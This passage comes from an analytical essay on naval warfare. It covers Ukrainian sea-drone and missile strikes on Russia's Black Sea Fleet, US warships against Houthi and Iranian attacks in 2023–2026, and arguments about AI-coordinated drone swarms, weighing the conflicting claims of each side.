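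The *Moskva* carried long- and short-range anti-aircraft missiles and rapid-fire guns, so two subsonic missiles should not have saturated her defences. An unauthenticated document, said to be her readiness report from shortly before the invasion, lists many faulty weapons and sensors. If it is genuine, she belongs among the ships in Schulte's count that could have defended themselves but did not.

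Two hits is close to the average number needed to sink a ship in Schulte's data, although the *Moskva* was much bigger than most of the ships he studied. It also carried sixteen very large missiles on its open deck.

After losing the cruiser Moskva, Russian warships kept farther from the Ukrainian coast. In June 2022, Ukraine used American-made Harpoon missiles to sink a tug carrying supplies to Snake Island, a Russian outpost near the approaches to Odesa. Russia abandoned the island two weeks later.

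### How the sea drones worked

Ukraine's early sea drones were motorboats about five and a half metres long, carrying a few hundred kilograms of explosive. They sat low in the water, which made them hard to see at night. Several would approach a ship from different directions, so that its gunners had to divide their fire, and a first hit could slow the ship and make it easier for the other boats to hit. An operator on land steered each boat by watching video from its camera, so these were swarms only in a loose sense.

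Ukraine's sea drone attacks depended on satellites it did not own. In September 2022, a group of drone boats heading for Sevastopol lost contact near Crimea, where Starlink was not providing service. Elon Musk, whose company runs Starlink, said he had refused a Ukrainian request to switch it on there. American officials also told reporters that they had helped Ukraine identify the *Moskva*, although the Pentagon denied providing specific targeting information.

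Aerial and sea drones made their first large attack on Russian ships in and around Sevastopol on 29 October 2022. Shephard Media's *Black Sea drone attack reaffirms threat to naval vessels* reported damage to the frigate *Admiral Makarov*, but the damage seems to have been light. In August 2023, a sea drone crippled the landing ship *Olenegorsky Gornyak* near Novorossiysk. In September, British- and French-made cruise missiles wrecked a landing ship and a submarine in dry dock at Sevastopol and hit the fleet's headquarters. The fleet's main withdrawal followed these strikes.

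The table lists the main losses supported by more than a Ukrainian claim. Displacements are approximate. The table uses "at sea" because the videos do not always show whether a ship was moving.

| Date | Ship | Tons | Weapon | Where | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | *Saratov*, landing ship | 4,700 | Ballistic missile | Moored, Berdiansk | Russian official confirmed |
| April 2022 | *Moskva*, cruiser | 12,000 | Two anti-ship missiles | At sea | Russia admits the loss but not the cause |
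| September 2023 | *Minsk*, landing ship | 4,100 | Cruise missile | Dry dock, Sevastopol | Photographs; Russia said it would repair her |
| September 2023 | *Rostov-on-Don*, submarine | 2,350 surfaced | Cruise missile | Dry dock, Sevastopol | Photographs; Russia said it would repair her |
| November 2023 | *Askold*, missile corvette | 800 | Cruise missile | Shipyard, Kerch | Photographs |
| December 2023 | *Novocherkassk*, landing ship | 4,100 | Cruise missiles | Moored, Feodosia | Video; Russia admitted damage |
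| February 2024 | *Ivanovets*, missile corvette | 500 | Sea drones | At sea, near Donuzlav | Ukrainian video; unofficial Russian reports |
| February 2024 | *Tsezar Kunikov*, landing ship | 4,100 | Sea drones | At sea, off Crimea | Ukrainian video; unofficial Russian reports |
| March 2024 | *Sergey Kotov*, patrol ship | 1,700 | Sea drones | At sea, near the Kerch Strait | Ukrainian video; unofficial Russian reports |
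| July 2026 | *Izumrud*, border patrol ship | 750 | Sea drone | Reportedly docked | Ukrainian claim and satellite image |
| November 2026 | *Merkury*, corvette | 2,200 | Seven sea drones | Moored, Benghazi | Independent satellite images |

None of these was a capital ship. The largest vessel that sea drones have sunk, the *Tsezar Kunikov*, was an old landing ship less than half the size of an American destroyer.

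In early 2024, sea drones sank three Russian ships at sea in five weeks, at least one of which was firing at them. Ukraine's missiles had rarely sunk a ship at sea since the *Moskva*. A cruise missile aimed at a fixed position can hit a ship in dock, but a drone operator watching a camera can follow a ship as it turns.

The *Izumrud* is the least certain entry. The Insider's *Ukraine reports sinking FSB patrol ship Izumrud* describes a satellite image published by Ukraine's navy that shows the ship partly under water, and says Russia had not commented. Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine sinks Russian ship miles away from rumored Putin sea stronghold* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the ship was docked at the resort of Gelendzhik.

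### Did the attacks become more successful?

Nobody can calculate the drones' success rate without a count of failures, and neither side has a reason to give an honest one. Ukraine releases videos of hits, while Russia announces how many drones it has destroyed and seldom admits that any got through.

Ukraine's sea drones improved between 2022 and 2026, but their greater success in the later of two attacks also reflects an easier target. By Russia's count, seven sea drones and nine aircraft took part in the Sevastopol attack of October 2022. They sank nothing. In November 2026, seven sea drones sank the *Merkury*. The first group had to get at warships in and around their main base, while the *Merkury* had been sitting in a foreign port for days.

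The *Sergey Kotov* shows why a low success rate might be enough. Ukraine reported damaging her in September 2023 and sank her six months later. A ship with a 90% chance of surviving each attack has only a 35% chance of surviving ten. Ukraine's military intelligence service valued her at $65 million, and the boats that sank her reportedly cost about $270,000 each. If every attack used ten boats, Ukraine would break even with one success in 24 attacks. The torpedo boats of the 1880s offered similar odds in theory, but they had crews, and few navies would have repeatedly sent men out at those odds.

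### Russia's defences and Ukraine's answers

Russia closed its harbours with floating barriers and nets. An essay for the Center for Maritime Strategy shows a picture of the nets at Sevastopol beside one of a Russian battleship with its torpedo nets out in 1905. Russia also put more machine guns on its ships and sent helicopters and aircraft to hunt the sea drones, which could not shoot back.

Withdrawal probably protected the fleet best. After the spring of 2024, Ukraine's sea drones sank few warships of any size. Better defences may explain some of the decline, but the remaining ships also spent much less time within the drones' range. Russia preserved the fleet partly by giving up waters that Ukraine wanted it to leave.

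Ukraine armed some of its sea drones with anti-aircraft missiles to counter Russian helicopters. It says that one shot down a helicopter on 31 December 2024 and that others shot down two Su-30 fighters in May 2025. It released video of the attacks, but Russia has not officially confirmed the losses. From early 2025, Ukrainian sea drones also carried small aerial drones close to the coast and launched them at targets on land.

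On 15 December 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, said that underwater drones had crippled a Kilo-class submarine at its berth in Novorossiysk. The Black Sea Fleet denied any damage. Video shows a large explosion beside the pier near the submarine's stern, and satellite images show damage to the pier, but neither proves whether the hull was damaged. If the SBU is right, this was the first time an underwater drone had disabled a submarine. The submarine was on the surface in a known place, though, without the concealment that normally protects it.

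In 2026 Ukraine made Novorossiysk dangerous too. Missiles hit two frigates and a corvette there on the night of 9 September, according to *Long Neptune Strike* (Gossrow, 2026). Aerial drones had hit both frigates in August, and the Russians seem to have rearranged the moorings afterwards to make aiming harder. The missiles did far more damage than the drones, probably because their warheads were much heavier. In November a Ukrainian analyst reported a hit on another missile corvette, the *Naro-Fominsk*, in BlackSeaNews' *Вражено ракетний корвет "каліброносець" «Наро-Фомінськ»* (2026), but so far only the Ukrainian side has reported it.

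Gossrow also counted 17 Russian ships and submarines in the Black Sea and Caspian fleets that can fire Kalibr cruise missiles. Damage had put six out of service, and three were stuck outside the Black Sea because Turkey had closed the straits to warships. The other eight were still active. A corvette hit in September had recently fired Kalibrs at Kyiv, according to The Insider's *Ukraine says it hit three Russian warships in Novorossiysk* (2026). After more than four years of war, the fleet could no longer blockade Odesa, but it could still bombard Ukraine from waters near its own ports.

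Russia has also adopted sea drones. In August 2025 it said one had sunk the Ukrainian reconnaissance ship *Simferopol* in the Danube estuary, according to Editorji's *Moscow deploys drone boat for first time, sinks Ukrainian Navy ship*. *The drone boat type that sank Russian patrol ship Izumrud* (Zoria, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Ukraine's navy was claiming a second victory by one of its sea drones over a Russian sea drone.

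### What reopened the export route

In July 2023, Russia withdrew from a United Nations agreement that had let Ukraine ship grain. Ukraine then opened its own route along the coast past Romania and Bulgaria to Turkey. The Ukrainian government says the route carried more than 60 million tons of cargo in its first year. To enforce a blockade, Russian warships would have had to stop and search merchant ships close to Ukraine's coast, and missiles and sea drones had made that too dangerous.

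Sea denial was probably necessary for this, but other things helped. Most of the route runs through the waters of NATO members, which Russia did not want to fight. The Ukrainian government helped arrange insurance. In August 2023 a sea drone damaged a Russian tanker near the Kerch Strait, a warning that Russia's own exports were vulnerable.

Ukraine does not fully control the route. *Российские военные поразили морское судно в акватории Черного моря* (2026), published by the Russian state agency RIA Novosti on 27 November 2026, reported the Russian military's claim that it had hit a ship south-west of Odesa that was bringing military cargo to Ukraine. Russia can still attack merchant ships and ports from the air, and Ukraine depends on Russia not sinking enough ships to scare off the rest.

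By the summer of 2026 Ukraine was attacking Russian shipping on a much larger scale. The Polish research institute OSW (2026) reports that the commander of Ukraine's drone forces claimed hits on 116 vessels in the Black Sea and the Sea of Azov between 6 and 14 July, and on 67 more by 20 July. A hit may mean anything from a small fire to a sinking. A comment reproduced in RUSI's *Ukraine turns Sea of Azov into graveyard for Russian ships* (2026) concluded that a sea lane can be interdicted without a navy.

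That is true of the Sea of Azov, but two hours after being sighted, a carrier could be anywhere in an area about as large as that sea.

### How far the case generalizes

Russia was handicapped by the closed straits as well as the short distances. It could not bring in either of the *Moskva*'s sister ships to replace her, whereas the United States could send more ships to most of the places where it might fight. Some of Russia's losses were also avoidable, because it left large landing ships in ports within range of Ukrainian missiles even after losing the *Saratov* in port.

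Yet navies have often used an enemy's incompetence as an excuse not to learn from its defeats. *A Break in the Clouds*, by Hoffman and Garrett, describes how observers of the battle of Tsushima found support for what they already believed. The American strategist Alfred Thayer Mahan thought it showed the value of many medium guns, while the gunnery reformer William Sims drew the opposite conclusion and won the argument. Almost nobody except the Japanese took the lessons about night fighting seriously, which contributed to the US Navy's defeat off Savo Island in 1942. Hoffman and Garrett want the US Navy to study the Black Sea and speed up work on its own uncrewed vessels. They have worked on military reform for years, so they too may be finding support for what they already believed.

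The sinking of the *Merkury* on 22 November 2026 partly tests the claim that sea drones work only in the Black Sea. She was at Benghazi in eastern Libya, well over a thousand kilometres from Ukraine. Meduza's *Ukrainian sea drones sink Russian warship in Libya, killing Russians and Libyans* (2026) says she had been in port for several days to refuel and resupply. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said seven sea drones sank her. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine war latest* (2026) adds that the attack destroyed a military helicopter. Casualty reports conflict. Al Jazeera's sources reported Russian and Libyan deaths, while medical sources quoted in Bickerton's *Russian Black Sea Warship Explodes in Libyan Naval Base* (2026) reported only injuries.

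Sources told the Associated Press that the drones came from a Ukrainian-controlled base in western Libya. *Семь морских дронов и месяцы подготовки* (Бурдейная, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Ukraine had prepared in secret for months. Using a friendly shore near the target meant the drones did not have to cross the Mediterranean. A navy that uses ports around the world has to worry about all of them, as the United States learned in 2000 when suicide bombers in a small boat crippled the destroyer *Cole* at Aden. But the attack at Benghazi hardly changes the risk to ships on the open ocean, far from any such base.

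The case therefore seems to generalize to harbours and narrow seas, including some where large navies need to operate. It provides little evidence about whether the same boats could find and catch a carrier strike group in the Pacific.

### Bigger boats

The historian Richard Dunley expects sea drones to follow the path of the torpedo boat, which grew into the destroyer. *The fate of Russia's navy does not invalidate ours*, published by Open Forum, argues that small attack drones lack the range and seaworthiness an ocean-going navy needs, and that adding these qualities will make the drones larger, more complex and more expensive. Dunley thinks sea drones are more likely to become the surface warships of the future than to make surface warships obsolete.

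Ukraine's boats have moved some way in that direction. StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2026) describes a new boat nine or ten metres long with a bay for mines. In 2022 Ukraine was asking donors for about $250,000 per sea drone, and the recent model in Hammes's slides costs $700,000. Anti-aircraft missiles and aerial drones add to the cost.

But sea drones have still grown only modestly compared with torpedo boats, and they can stay small for longer because they have no crew to suffer in rough water. Even at $700,000 each, Ukraine could buy about 90 for what it says the *Sergey Kotov* was worth.

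## American warships in the Red Sea and the Iran war, 2023 to 2026

Most of the Russian ships that Ukraine sank were old, poorly defended or tied up in port. American warships have been harder targets for cheap weapons. They began fighting the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen and gets weapons from Iran, in late 2023, and Iran in February 2026. American commanders say that no enemy weapon has hit an American warship in either campaign. But most container ships still avoid the Red Sea, and in December 2026 Iran was still attacking tankers around the Strait of Hormuz.

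### The Houthi campaign

The Houthis began attacking merchant ships in November 2023, saying they were supporting the Palestinians in Gaza, and soon also fired at the warships protecting those ships. A Pentagon spokesman said in March 2025 that the Houthis had attacked American warships 174 times and merchant ships 145 times. They used one-way attack drones, cruise missiles, explosive boats and anti-ship ballistic missiles, the last of which nobody had fired in combat before.

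Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, who commanded the Navy's surface forces, said in January 2025 that its ships had used about 120 SM-2 and 80 SM-6 interceptors, 20 other missiles and 160 five-inch shells in fifteen months. Two destroyers have almost enough launch tubes to carry all 200 SM-2s and SM-6s. The total was low partly because the Houthis spread out their attacks. In one of the largest, on 9 January 2024, they launched 18 drones, two cruise missiles and a ballistic missile, and several destroyers and a carrier's fighters shot them down together. The campaign was therefore only a light test of premise 3, that enough weapons arrive together to beat the defence.

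Even so, the defence came close to failing. On 30 January 2024 a cruise missile got within about a mile of the destroyer *Gravely* before the ship's gun, its last line of defence, stopped it, American officials told CNN. A typical subsonic missile covers that distance in about six seconds. Michael Knights, a specialist on the Houthis, has reported that a ballistic missile fell about 200 metres from the carrier *Eisenhower* and that nobody tried to intercept it. If he is right, the carrier escaped because the missile was inaccurate.

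The carrier *Harry S. Truman* lost three fighters during its 2024–25 deployment, none of them to a Houthi hit. In December 2024 the cruiser *Gettysburg*, one of its escorts, shot one down by mistake. On 28 April 2025 another rolled out of the hangar and into the sea during a hard turn. Cockburn says the ship was avoiding a drone, but the Navy's investigation attributed the turn to a ballistic missile and the loss partly to the jet's brakes. On 6 May a third fighter went over the side after the gear that stops aircraft on landing failed. The Houthi threat contributed to the first two losses, because crews who expect an attack shoot sooner and turn harder.

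In March 2025 President Trump began a bombing campaign against the Houthis, and on 6 May he announced a truce under which the Houthis would not attack American ships. They sank two more merchant ships that July, bringing their total to four. Jackson estimates that the munitions used to defend Red Sea shipping cost about $1 billion.

Container traffic through the Suez Canal fell by about 75% in 2024 and did not recover, even when the Houthis paused their attacks. Jackson says the route around Africa adds about 4,000 miles and 10 to 14 days to a voyage between Asia and Europe, and that this detour cut the world's effective container capacity by about 9%. The warships protected themselves very well and saved many merchant ships, but they did not persuade shipping companies to return to the route.

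### Iran loses its fleet and closes the strait

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces soon destroyed much of Iran's conventional navy. On 4 March an American submarine sank the frigate *Dena* as it returned from exercises off India, according to Brookings' *A sinking feeling* (2026). US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, said in early March that it had set fire to the *Shahid Bagheri*, a container ship that Iran had converted into a drone carrier.

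Critics of the aircraft carrier propose converted merchant ships as one of its cheap replacements. This one was out of action within about a week. It was a poor test of the idea, since Iran could not protect its ships from American aircraft. But a converted container ship is still large, and an enemy can find it about as easily as any other large ship.

Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz on 4 March with mobile missile launchers, drones and small boats, which were spread along its coast and much harder to destroy. On 10 March it announced that it had mined the shipping channels. Viscovich points out in *The Iran War Highlights New Realities and Changing Paradigms* that whether Iran had laid the mines mattered less than whether shipowners believed it had. By early May, as many as 2,000 merchant ships were reportedly stuck in the Persian Gulf.

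In April Iran began to give some ships permission to pass, but on 18 April it attacked the tanker *Sanmar Herald*, which had valid clearance. An American operation to escort ships along the Omani side of the strait ended in early May after moving only a few.

### Missiles at the carriers

On 1 March Iran said it had fired four ballistic missiles at the carrier *Abraham Lincoln*. Central Command replied that the missiles "didn't even come close", according to Mothership's *US dismisses Iran’s claim of missile strike on aircraft carrier* (2026). *Videos do not show missile strike on USS Abraham Lincoln* (Tuquero, 2026) found that videos said to show the ship burning were false, including one from a different war in 2025.

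Three weeks later Trump described a far larger attack. Naval Today's *Trump* (2026) quotes him saying that Iran had fired 101 missiles at the *Lincoln* and that "every single one was knocked down". He has retold the story many times since, with changing details.

| Version | Missiles | Speed | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 101 | "Very fast" | Not given |
| Another version | 100 | 2,000 miles per hour | Not given |
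| 8 July | 111 | Not given | Over one hour |
| 3 November | 111 | 4,000 miles per hour | Almost all at once |

The July version comes from The Straits Times' *Trump says Japan, rather than Iran, fired missiles at US ship* (2026), whose title refers to a slip of the tongue. The November version comes from the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), which relayed a Fox News interview. In it, Trump dated the attack to about six months earlier, which would be May, although he had already told the story in March. 19FortyFive suggested the missiles probably included the Qader, a low-flying cruise missile, but the Qader is slower than sound and could not have reached either speed Trump gave.

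The timing matters most for premise 3. If the 111 missiles arrived over an hour, one came every 32 seconds on average, and a group of several warships could have engaged them a few at a time. If they all arrived together, this was by far the heaviest missile salvo any fleet has survived, and critics of the carrier would have to explain how the defence stopped it. If 111 is the total for several weeks of war, the attacks may have been no heavier than the Houthis'.

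The claim that no missile hit is much easier to believe than the count. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that Iran had consistently targeted the carriers but had hit "zero" carriers or large warships, according to 19FortyFive. The *Lincoln* kept flying aircraft and was returning to San Diego in October. A fire or a damaged flight deck would have been hard to keep secret, because several thousand sailors would have known about it and could have told their families.

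Iran also fired missiles and drones at three Navy ships on 7 May (Ceder, 2026, *US and Iran exchange fire*). Central Command has also denied that any of the later attacks hit a ship.

### The attacks of September

On 5 September Iran fired ballistic missiles at an American carrier and a destroyer enforcing a blockade of Iranian ports. *IRGC ballistic missile retaliation forces US aircraft carrier, destroyer to flee* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, presented the attack as a victory, and Iranian officials said both ships were damaged. Central Command denied that either ship was damaged and attacked three Iranian oil tankers in response.

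Over the next few days Iran attacked again and said it had badly damaged two destroyers, the *Delbert D. Black* and the *John Paul Jones*. In Naval Today's *Iran says ballistic missiles struck two US Navy destroyers* (2026), Central Command says instead that Iran aimed at one warship twice and that the ship evaded both attacks. This time it destroyed five tankers.

Neither government is neutral, but later events fit the American account better. In October, the captain of the carrier *George Washington*, which was operating in the Arabian Sea, told visiting reporters that every Iranian attempt to hit American ships had failed (Hilotin 2026, *Iran’s strikes on US ships near Hormuz ‘unsuccessful’*). Iran has given few details of the damage it claims.

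The American accounts do not make clear why the missiles missed. Central Command said that the missiles of 1 March came nowhere near the *Lincoln* and that the warship attacked in September evaded them. If Iran aimed at the wrong patch of sea, its kill chain failed before the ships needed their interceptors. That would be good evidence about premise 2 (finding and reaching the ship) but almost none about premise 3.

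Hamidreza Azizi, an Iran analyst at the International Crisis Group, thought the September attacks crossed a threshold because Iran's earlier direct attacks on American forces had mostly been on land bases. *After hitting oil tankers, Iran targets Navy warships* (Ma, 2026) quotes his warning that there was no reason to assume the next attempt would also fail. Ma also cites a Financial Times report that Russia was secretly helping Iran develop supersonic cruise missiles, which would leave ships less time to respond.

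### Sea drones on both sides

In July the United States used sea drones in combat for the first time, attacking a site at Bandar Abbas where Iran maintained submarines and ships. CBS News' *U.S. uses sea drones in combat for first time* (2026) reports that the military released a video of the attack. The target was fixed and in a harbour, the kind of place where Ukraine's drones had also done well. The United States also used sea drones to hunt mines, and one helped rescue the crew of a helicopter that had come down near the strait.

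Iran has started to use uncrewed boats to lay mines. On 29 November American forces watched Iran's Revolutionary Guard launch an uncrewed boat carrying mines, and an aircraft destroyed it before it could lay any. Schuler (2026), in *U.S. Strike Reveals Iran Is Still Trying to Mine Strait of Hormuz*, notes that Central Command had finished clearing the shipping lanes in August and had to attack Iran's minelaying forces again a week later. Central Command destroyed a second uncrewed minelayer on 3 December (Schuler, 2026, *U.S. Destroys Second Iranian Mine-Laying Drone as Hormuz Threat Persists*). The next day the Revolutionary Guard said that three tankers had hit mines since the previous evening. Nobody has independently confirmed that claim or several similar ones.

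Laying mines may suit a cheap drone better than attacking a warship. The drone needs only to reach a known shipping lane and leave the mine where ships will pass, so Iran can skip the hardest steps of the kill chain. Michael Connell of the Center for Naval Analyses told Newsweek, for *Iran’s Emerging Drone Navy Could Cost the US Dearly* (2026), that sea drones are also useful against unarmed merchant ships, which probably have no effective defence against them. Both minelayers that Central Command has reported were easy targets for aircraft, though. Nobody outside Iran knows how many others got through, if any.

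### How far the strait has reopened

Before the war about 138 ships a day passed through Hormuz. By late May traffic had fallen below a tenth of normal, according to Jackson. In September Al-Monitor's *Hormuz shipping traffic falls to single digits, data shows* (2026) reported seven crossings in a day. More recent figures appear to contradict each other (gCaptain, *Hormuz Tanker Traffic Rises This Month Even as Attacks Increase*, 2026; gCaptain, *Gulf Oil Exports Edge Down in November*, 2026; EconoTimes, *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline*, 2026).

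| Period in 2026 | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Commercial crossings | Under 10% of pre-war level |
| Ten days to 10 September | Tracked crossings of all kinds | 15 a day |
| 1–19 November | Oil, fuel and gas tankers crossing | More than 26 a day |
| 1–25 November | Oil exports of seven Gulf states, by any route | 83% of pre-war level |
| Early December | Crossings by ships with transponders on | 6% of pre-war level |

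Much of the gap between 6% and 83% comes from ships that switch off their transponders to avoid attack. The export figure also includes oil that never passes through the strait, such as Saudi oil loaded on the Red Sea. EconoTimes mentions an estimate of 10 to 12 million barrels a day through Hormuz itself. The pre-war flow was about 20 million, so oil traffic had probably recovered to 50% to 60% of normal.

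It recovered while Iran was attacking more ships. At least 18 crude oil tankers came under attack in November, close to October's record. The International Maritime Organization has confirmed 147 damaging incidents and 26 deaths since the war began. Central Command says more than 4,000 merchant ships have crossed under American protection in recent months.

### Jackson and the insurers

Jackson thinks the Navy was wrong to measure success by the share of missiles its destroyers stopped. Shipowners and their insurers decide whether a strait is open, and they care about the chance of losing a ship next week. Bombing Iran's launchers may even make matters worse, because insurers see heavy fighting as a sign that the danger isn't over.

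He points to 1987, when Iran was attacking Kuwaiti tankers and the United States put eleven of them under the American flag. In his view, the government's promise to stand behind those ships did more to restore trade than their naval escorts did. He wants Washington to insure ships against war risk, run convoys on a published schedule, lower the chance of a hit to a level insurers can accept, and show how the war will end.

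Jackson's argument mainly concerns premise 5, whether the warship's job can be dropped or done by something else. He wants a government guarantee to do part of that job, but he says warships are needed to make the guarantee believable, so he does not predict the end of large ships. He explains well why container ships did not return to the Red Sea despite an excellent defence.

It fits the autumn of 2026 less well. Jackson proposed judging the campaign by the price of insurance and the number of ships sailing. In November, insurance prices were near their wartime high, yet tanker crossings rose. Insurers evidently have less power to stop shipping than Jackson thought when oil is valuable enough to cover the extra cost. A container line can use the route around Africa instead, but a tanker loading in Kuwait has no other way out.

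Jackson also cites the Chinese and Russian ships that Iran let through. He says Iran must be selling confidence rather than controlling the water, since nobody can grant partial control of a strait to one ship. This seems to me the essay's weakest argument.

 Anyone with a weapon can choose whom to shoot at, so selective passage is just what ordinary sea denial would look like.

### Farley and Cockburn on the carriers

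*Shooting at an Aircraft Carrier Is Not the Same as Hitting One* (Farley 2026) addresses premise 2. Iran would need sensors and communications for a whole kill chain to threaten a carrier seriously, and these cost far more than the missiles. Farley thinks Iran lacks such a system but expects reported Chinese and Russian help to make building one easier. A blockade also helps the attacker, because the ships enforcing it have to stay in the same region for months.

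He also explains Iran's motive. Months of attacks had made American bases in the region steadily harder to use, so the war depended more on naval aviation. Brookings' *The end of the American way of war?* (2026) counts more than 200 targets that Iran hit in seven countries. The attacks killed seven American service members and damaged dozens of aircraft, some of them parked in the open in predictable places. Land bases are the usual alternative to carriers, so this damage is evidence against premise 5.

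Cockburn emphasizes the carriers' limits, saying that the Houthis drove the *Truman* into retreat and that the Navy ordered the *Lincoln* to move 1,000 kilometres from Iran after a missile attack. The first claim is exaggerated, since the *Truman* stayed until after the truce. The second, if correct, matters more because 1,000 kilometres (about 540 nautical miles) is beyond the average reach of today's carrier aircraft without refuelling, and the aircraft that Iran damaged on land included refuelling planes. Viscovich adds that aircraft flying from so far away have to carry more fuel and fewer weapons.

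The Houthis had a similar effect on ships still on their way to the war. Viscovich says they kept two carrier groups out of the Bab el-Mandeb, the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea. One group stayed in the northern Red Sea, and the other, led by the *George H.W. Bush*, sailed around Africa.

Cockburn's best evidence therefore supports premise 4, that the defender cannot adapt at a bearable cost. Keeping a carrier safe used up much of its range and time, but the carriers still launched strikes and enforced a blockade, so the burden was evidently bearable against Iran.

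Cockburn also cites the *Gerald R. Ford*, the newest American carrier, which withdrew to Crete three weeks into the war after a laundry fire that took 30 hours to put out. He reports that the ship would need at least a year of repairs, and he suspects that an exhausted crew had sabotaged it. In August Fortune (2026) reported concerns about the mental health of sailors on the *Lincoln*, which had also been deployed for a very long time. The Navy has only eleven carriers, and it can lose the use of one to fire or exhaustion as well as to a missile.

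### Was the Navy defeated?

In July Mark Cancian, an analyst at CSIS, argued in Breaking Defense that the Navy had failed to prepare for a mission it had expected for decades. Wills replied in *There has been no US naval ‘failure’ in the Strait of Hormuz* that Iran had sunk no American ship and shot down no carrier aircraft. Wills is a retired naval officer who works for the Navy League, which campaigns for a strong navy.

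Wills's evidence bears on premises 3 and 4. Destroyers had repeatedly shot down drones, sometimes with five-inch guns instead of expensive missiles, and armed helicopters had repelled Iran's small boats. He also argued that Iran had not truly closed the strait, because ships were still using routes along its southern edge. That was a generous assessment in July, but the recovery in November makes it more plausible.

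Most importantly, Wills argues that the Navy could not have lost a battle for the strait because nobody had ordered it to force the strait. This is a fair defence of the Navy, but it doesn't show how useful its ships were. Brookings says the decision not to reopen Hormuz by force reflected how costly it had become to operate there, and that the Navy was reluctant to send destroyers into the Gulf regularly. The government also had a separate reason to hold back, because it was seeking a settlement with Iran. To the extent that fear of losing a $2.5 billion destroyer influenced the decision, Iran's weapons achieved sea denial without hitting a warship.

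American forces have since protected ships crossing the strait and kept some trade moving while Iran is still trying to close it, but this has required a large part of the fleet. In 1987 the United States had nearly 600 warships and could escort tankers without weakening its forces in the Atlantic or Pacific. It now has about 280, and *A sinking feeling* says the Iran war has drawn ships from every region. At the end of November 2026 the Navy was sending a third carrier.

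## AI-coordinated drone swarms: claims and demonstrations

The drones and missiles that the Houthis and Iran have fired at American warships seem to have flown to their targets separately. Supporters of AI-coordinated swarms think machines that work together would do better. Butson (2026), in *What Is A 'Jellyfish' Drone Swarm*, mentions an Iranian swarm but describes it only as alleged. The argument for coordinated swarms therefore rests on theory, tests and some fighting on land.

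### The case for many cheap weapons

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made an early case for swarms in *The Coming Swarm* (2014). He argued that large numbers of low-cost systems could impose costs on an enemy by overwhelming its defences. From 2001 to 2008, however, the US Navy's budget grew by 22% after inflation while its number of ships fell by 10% (Scharre, *Unleash the Swarm*, 2015).

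Scharre argued that "a deluge is not a swarm". Members of a swarm have to share information quickly, act on it without asking permission, and accept heavy losses. These demands are hard on human soldiers but suit robots. The first recommendation in the announcement of his report by CNAS (2014) was to build swarming boats to protect American ships from fast attack craft, and he did not conclude that warships were obsolete. That year the Navy had tested a similar idea on the James River in Virginia, where a group of small boats practised escorting a valuable ship.

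T. X. Hammes made a broader claim in July 2014, when he wrote in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, that new technology was shifting the balance of cost and effectiveness towards the "many and simple". In *Technologies Converge and Power Diffuses*, Hammes (2016) said that small, smart weapons "may simply overwhelm" a few very capable systems. In *Key Technologies and the Revolution of Small, Smart, and Cheap*, Hammes (2020) said that they would fundamentally change the character of war and might come to dominate conflicts between great powers.

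*Technologies Converge and Power Diffuses* cites the battleship as a historical example, describing aircraft as the small, smart and numerous weapons that swarmed and destroyed the "few and exquisite" ships. Most of those aircraft flew from carriers, though, so the example supports Hammes's account of what sank battleships but not his view of what a navy should buy instead.

The Marine Corps Association's *Exquisite and Insufficient* summarizes a related idea, which the political scientist Michael Horowitz calls "precision mass." Horowitz argues that accurate weapons are now cheap enough for armies to have in large numbers, whereas many analysts had expected accuracy to make large numbers unnecessary. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, expects production of such weapons to accelerate and uses Hughes's salvo equations to help explain their effect.

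A thousand accurate drones that never communicate would count as precision mass, though not as a swarm in the strict sense. Horowitz could therefore be right even if AI coordination proves disappointing.

The most recent of these claims, and one of the more careful, comes from *The Art of Swarming* (Jensen, 2026), a CSIS report published in October. Jensen starts from the problem that cheap sensors and long-range weapons have made it deadly to gather forces in one place, and argues that swarms can make attacking possible again, provided commanders have a clear idea of how to use them. Jensen considers how the United States, which has more aircraft carriers than any other country, might use swarms around Kaliningrad, in the Baltics and in the South China Sea.

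### What Chinese military writers expect

*PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (Ditter 2025), written for the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), examines Chinese military and technical writing from 2019 to 2024. One 2019 article, in the *People's Daily*, said American simulations had shown that ships with Aegis, the US Navy's main air defence system, could not deal with drone swarms. A Chinese journal later cited early research at the Naval Postgraduate School that simulated hundreds of eight-drone attacks on an Aegis destroyer, in which an average of 2.8 drones got through.

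If a real destroyer let through a third of the drones in such a small attack, the Houthis would probably have hit one, since they once sent 18 drones in a single raid. The American ships had help from each other and from fighter jets, but the simulated destroyer still seems weaker than real destroyers were by 2024.

Much of the writing on drone swarms gives them jobs other than sinking ships. According to a 2022 article, naval swarms are best suited to long reconnaissance, close inspection of enemy coasts, jamming and deception, and guiding long-range weapons. Drones used in these ways may be more dangerous to a carrier than drones that attack it directly. China already has missiles that could cripple a carrier, but in wartime it may be unable to track the carrier's position continuously. Drones that could do so would help to satisfy premise 2, that the attacker can find and reach the ship,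 even if their own warheads were too small to do serious damage.

In 2024 Chinese researchers simulated a force of only uncrewed aircraft and missiles blockading an island shaped roughly like Taiwan. They found that more drones, or better ones, "did not necessarily yield better results" once the force had reached a certain size and variety. Senior Colonel Wu Minwen, who teaches at China's National University of Defense Technology, expects uncrewed forces to work with crewed ones rather than make them obsolete.

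Chinese authors also worry about swarms attacking their own ships. An article from 2024 says that small drone swarms and uncrewed boats increasingly threaten China's fleets, which are "in urgent need" of a fast and affordable defence. Another, from 2021, cites American progress as a reason for China to speed up. American writers cite Chinese progress to urge their own country to do the same, so neither country's account of the other's swarms is disinterested.

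### What AI could add

AI coordination could help an attacker in at least five ways. Most of them bear on premise 2 or on premise 3, the premise that enough weapons arrive together to beat the defence.

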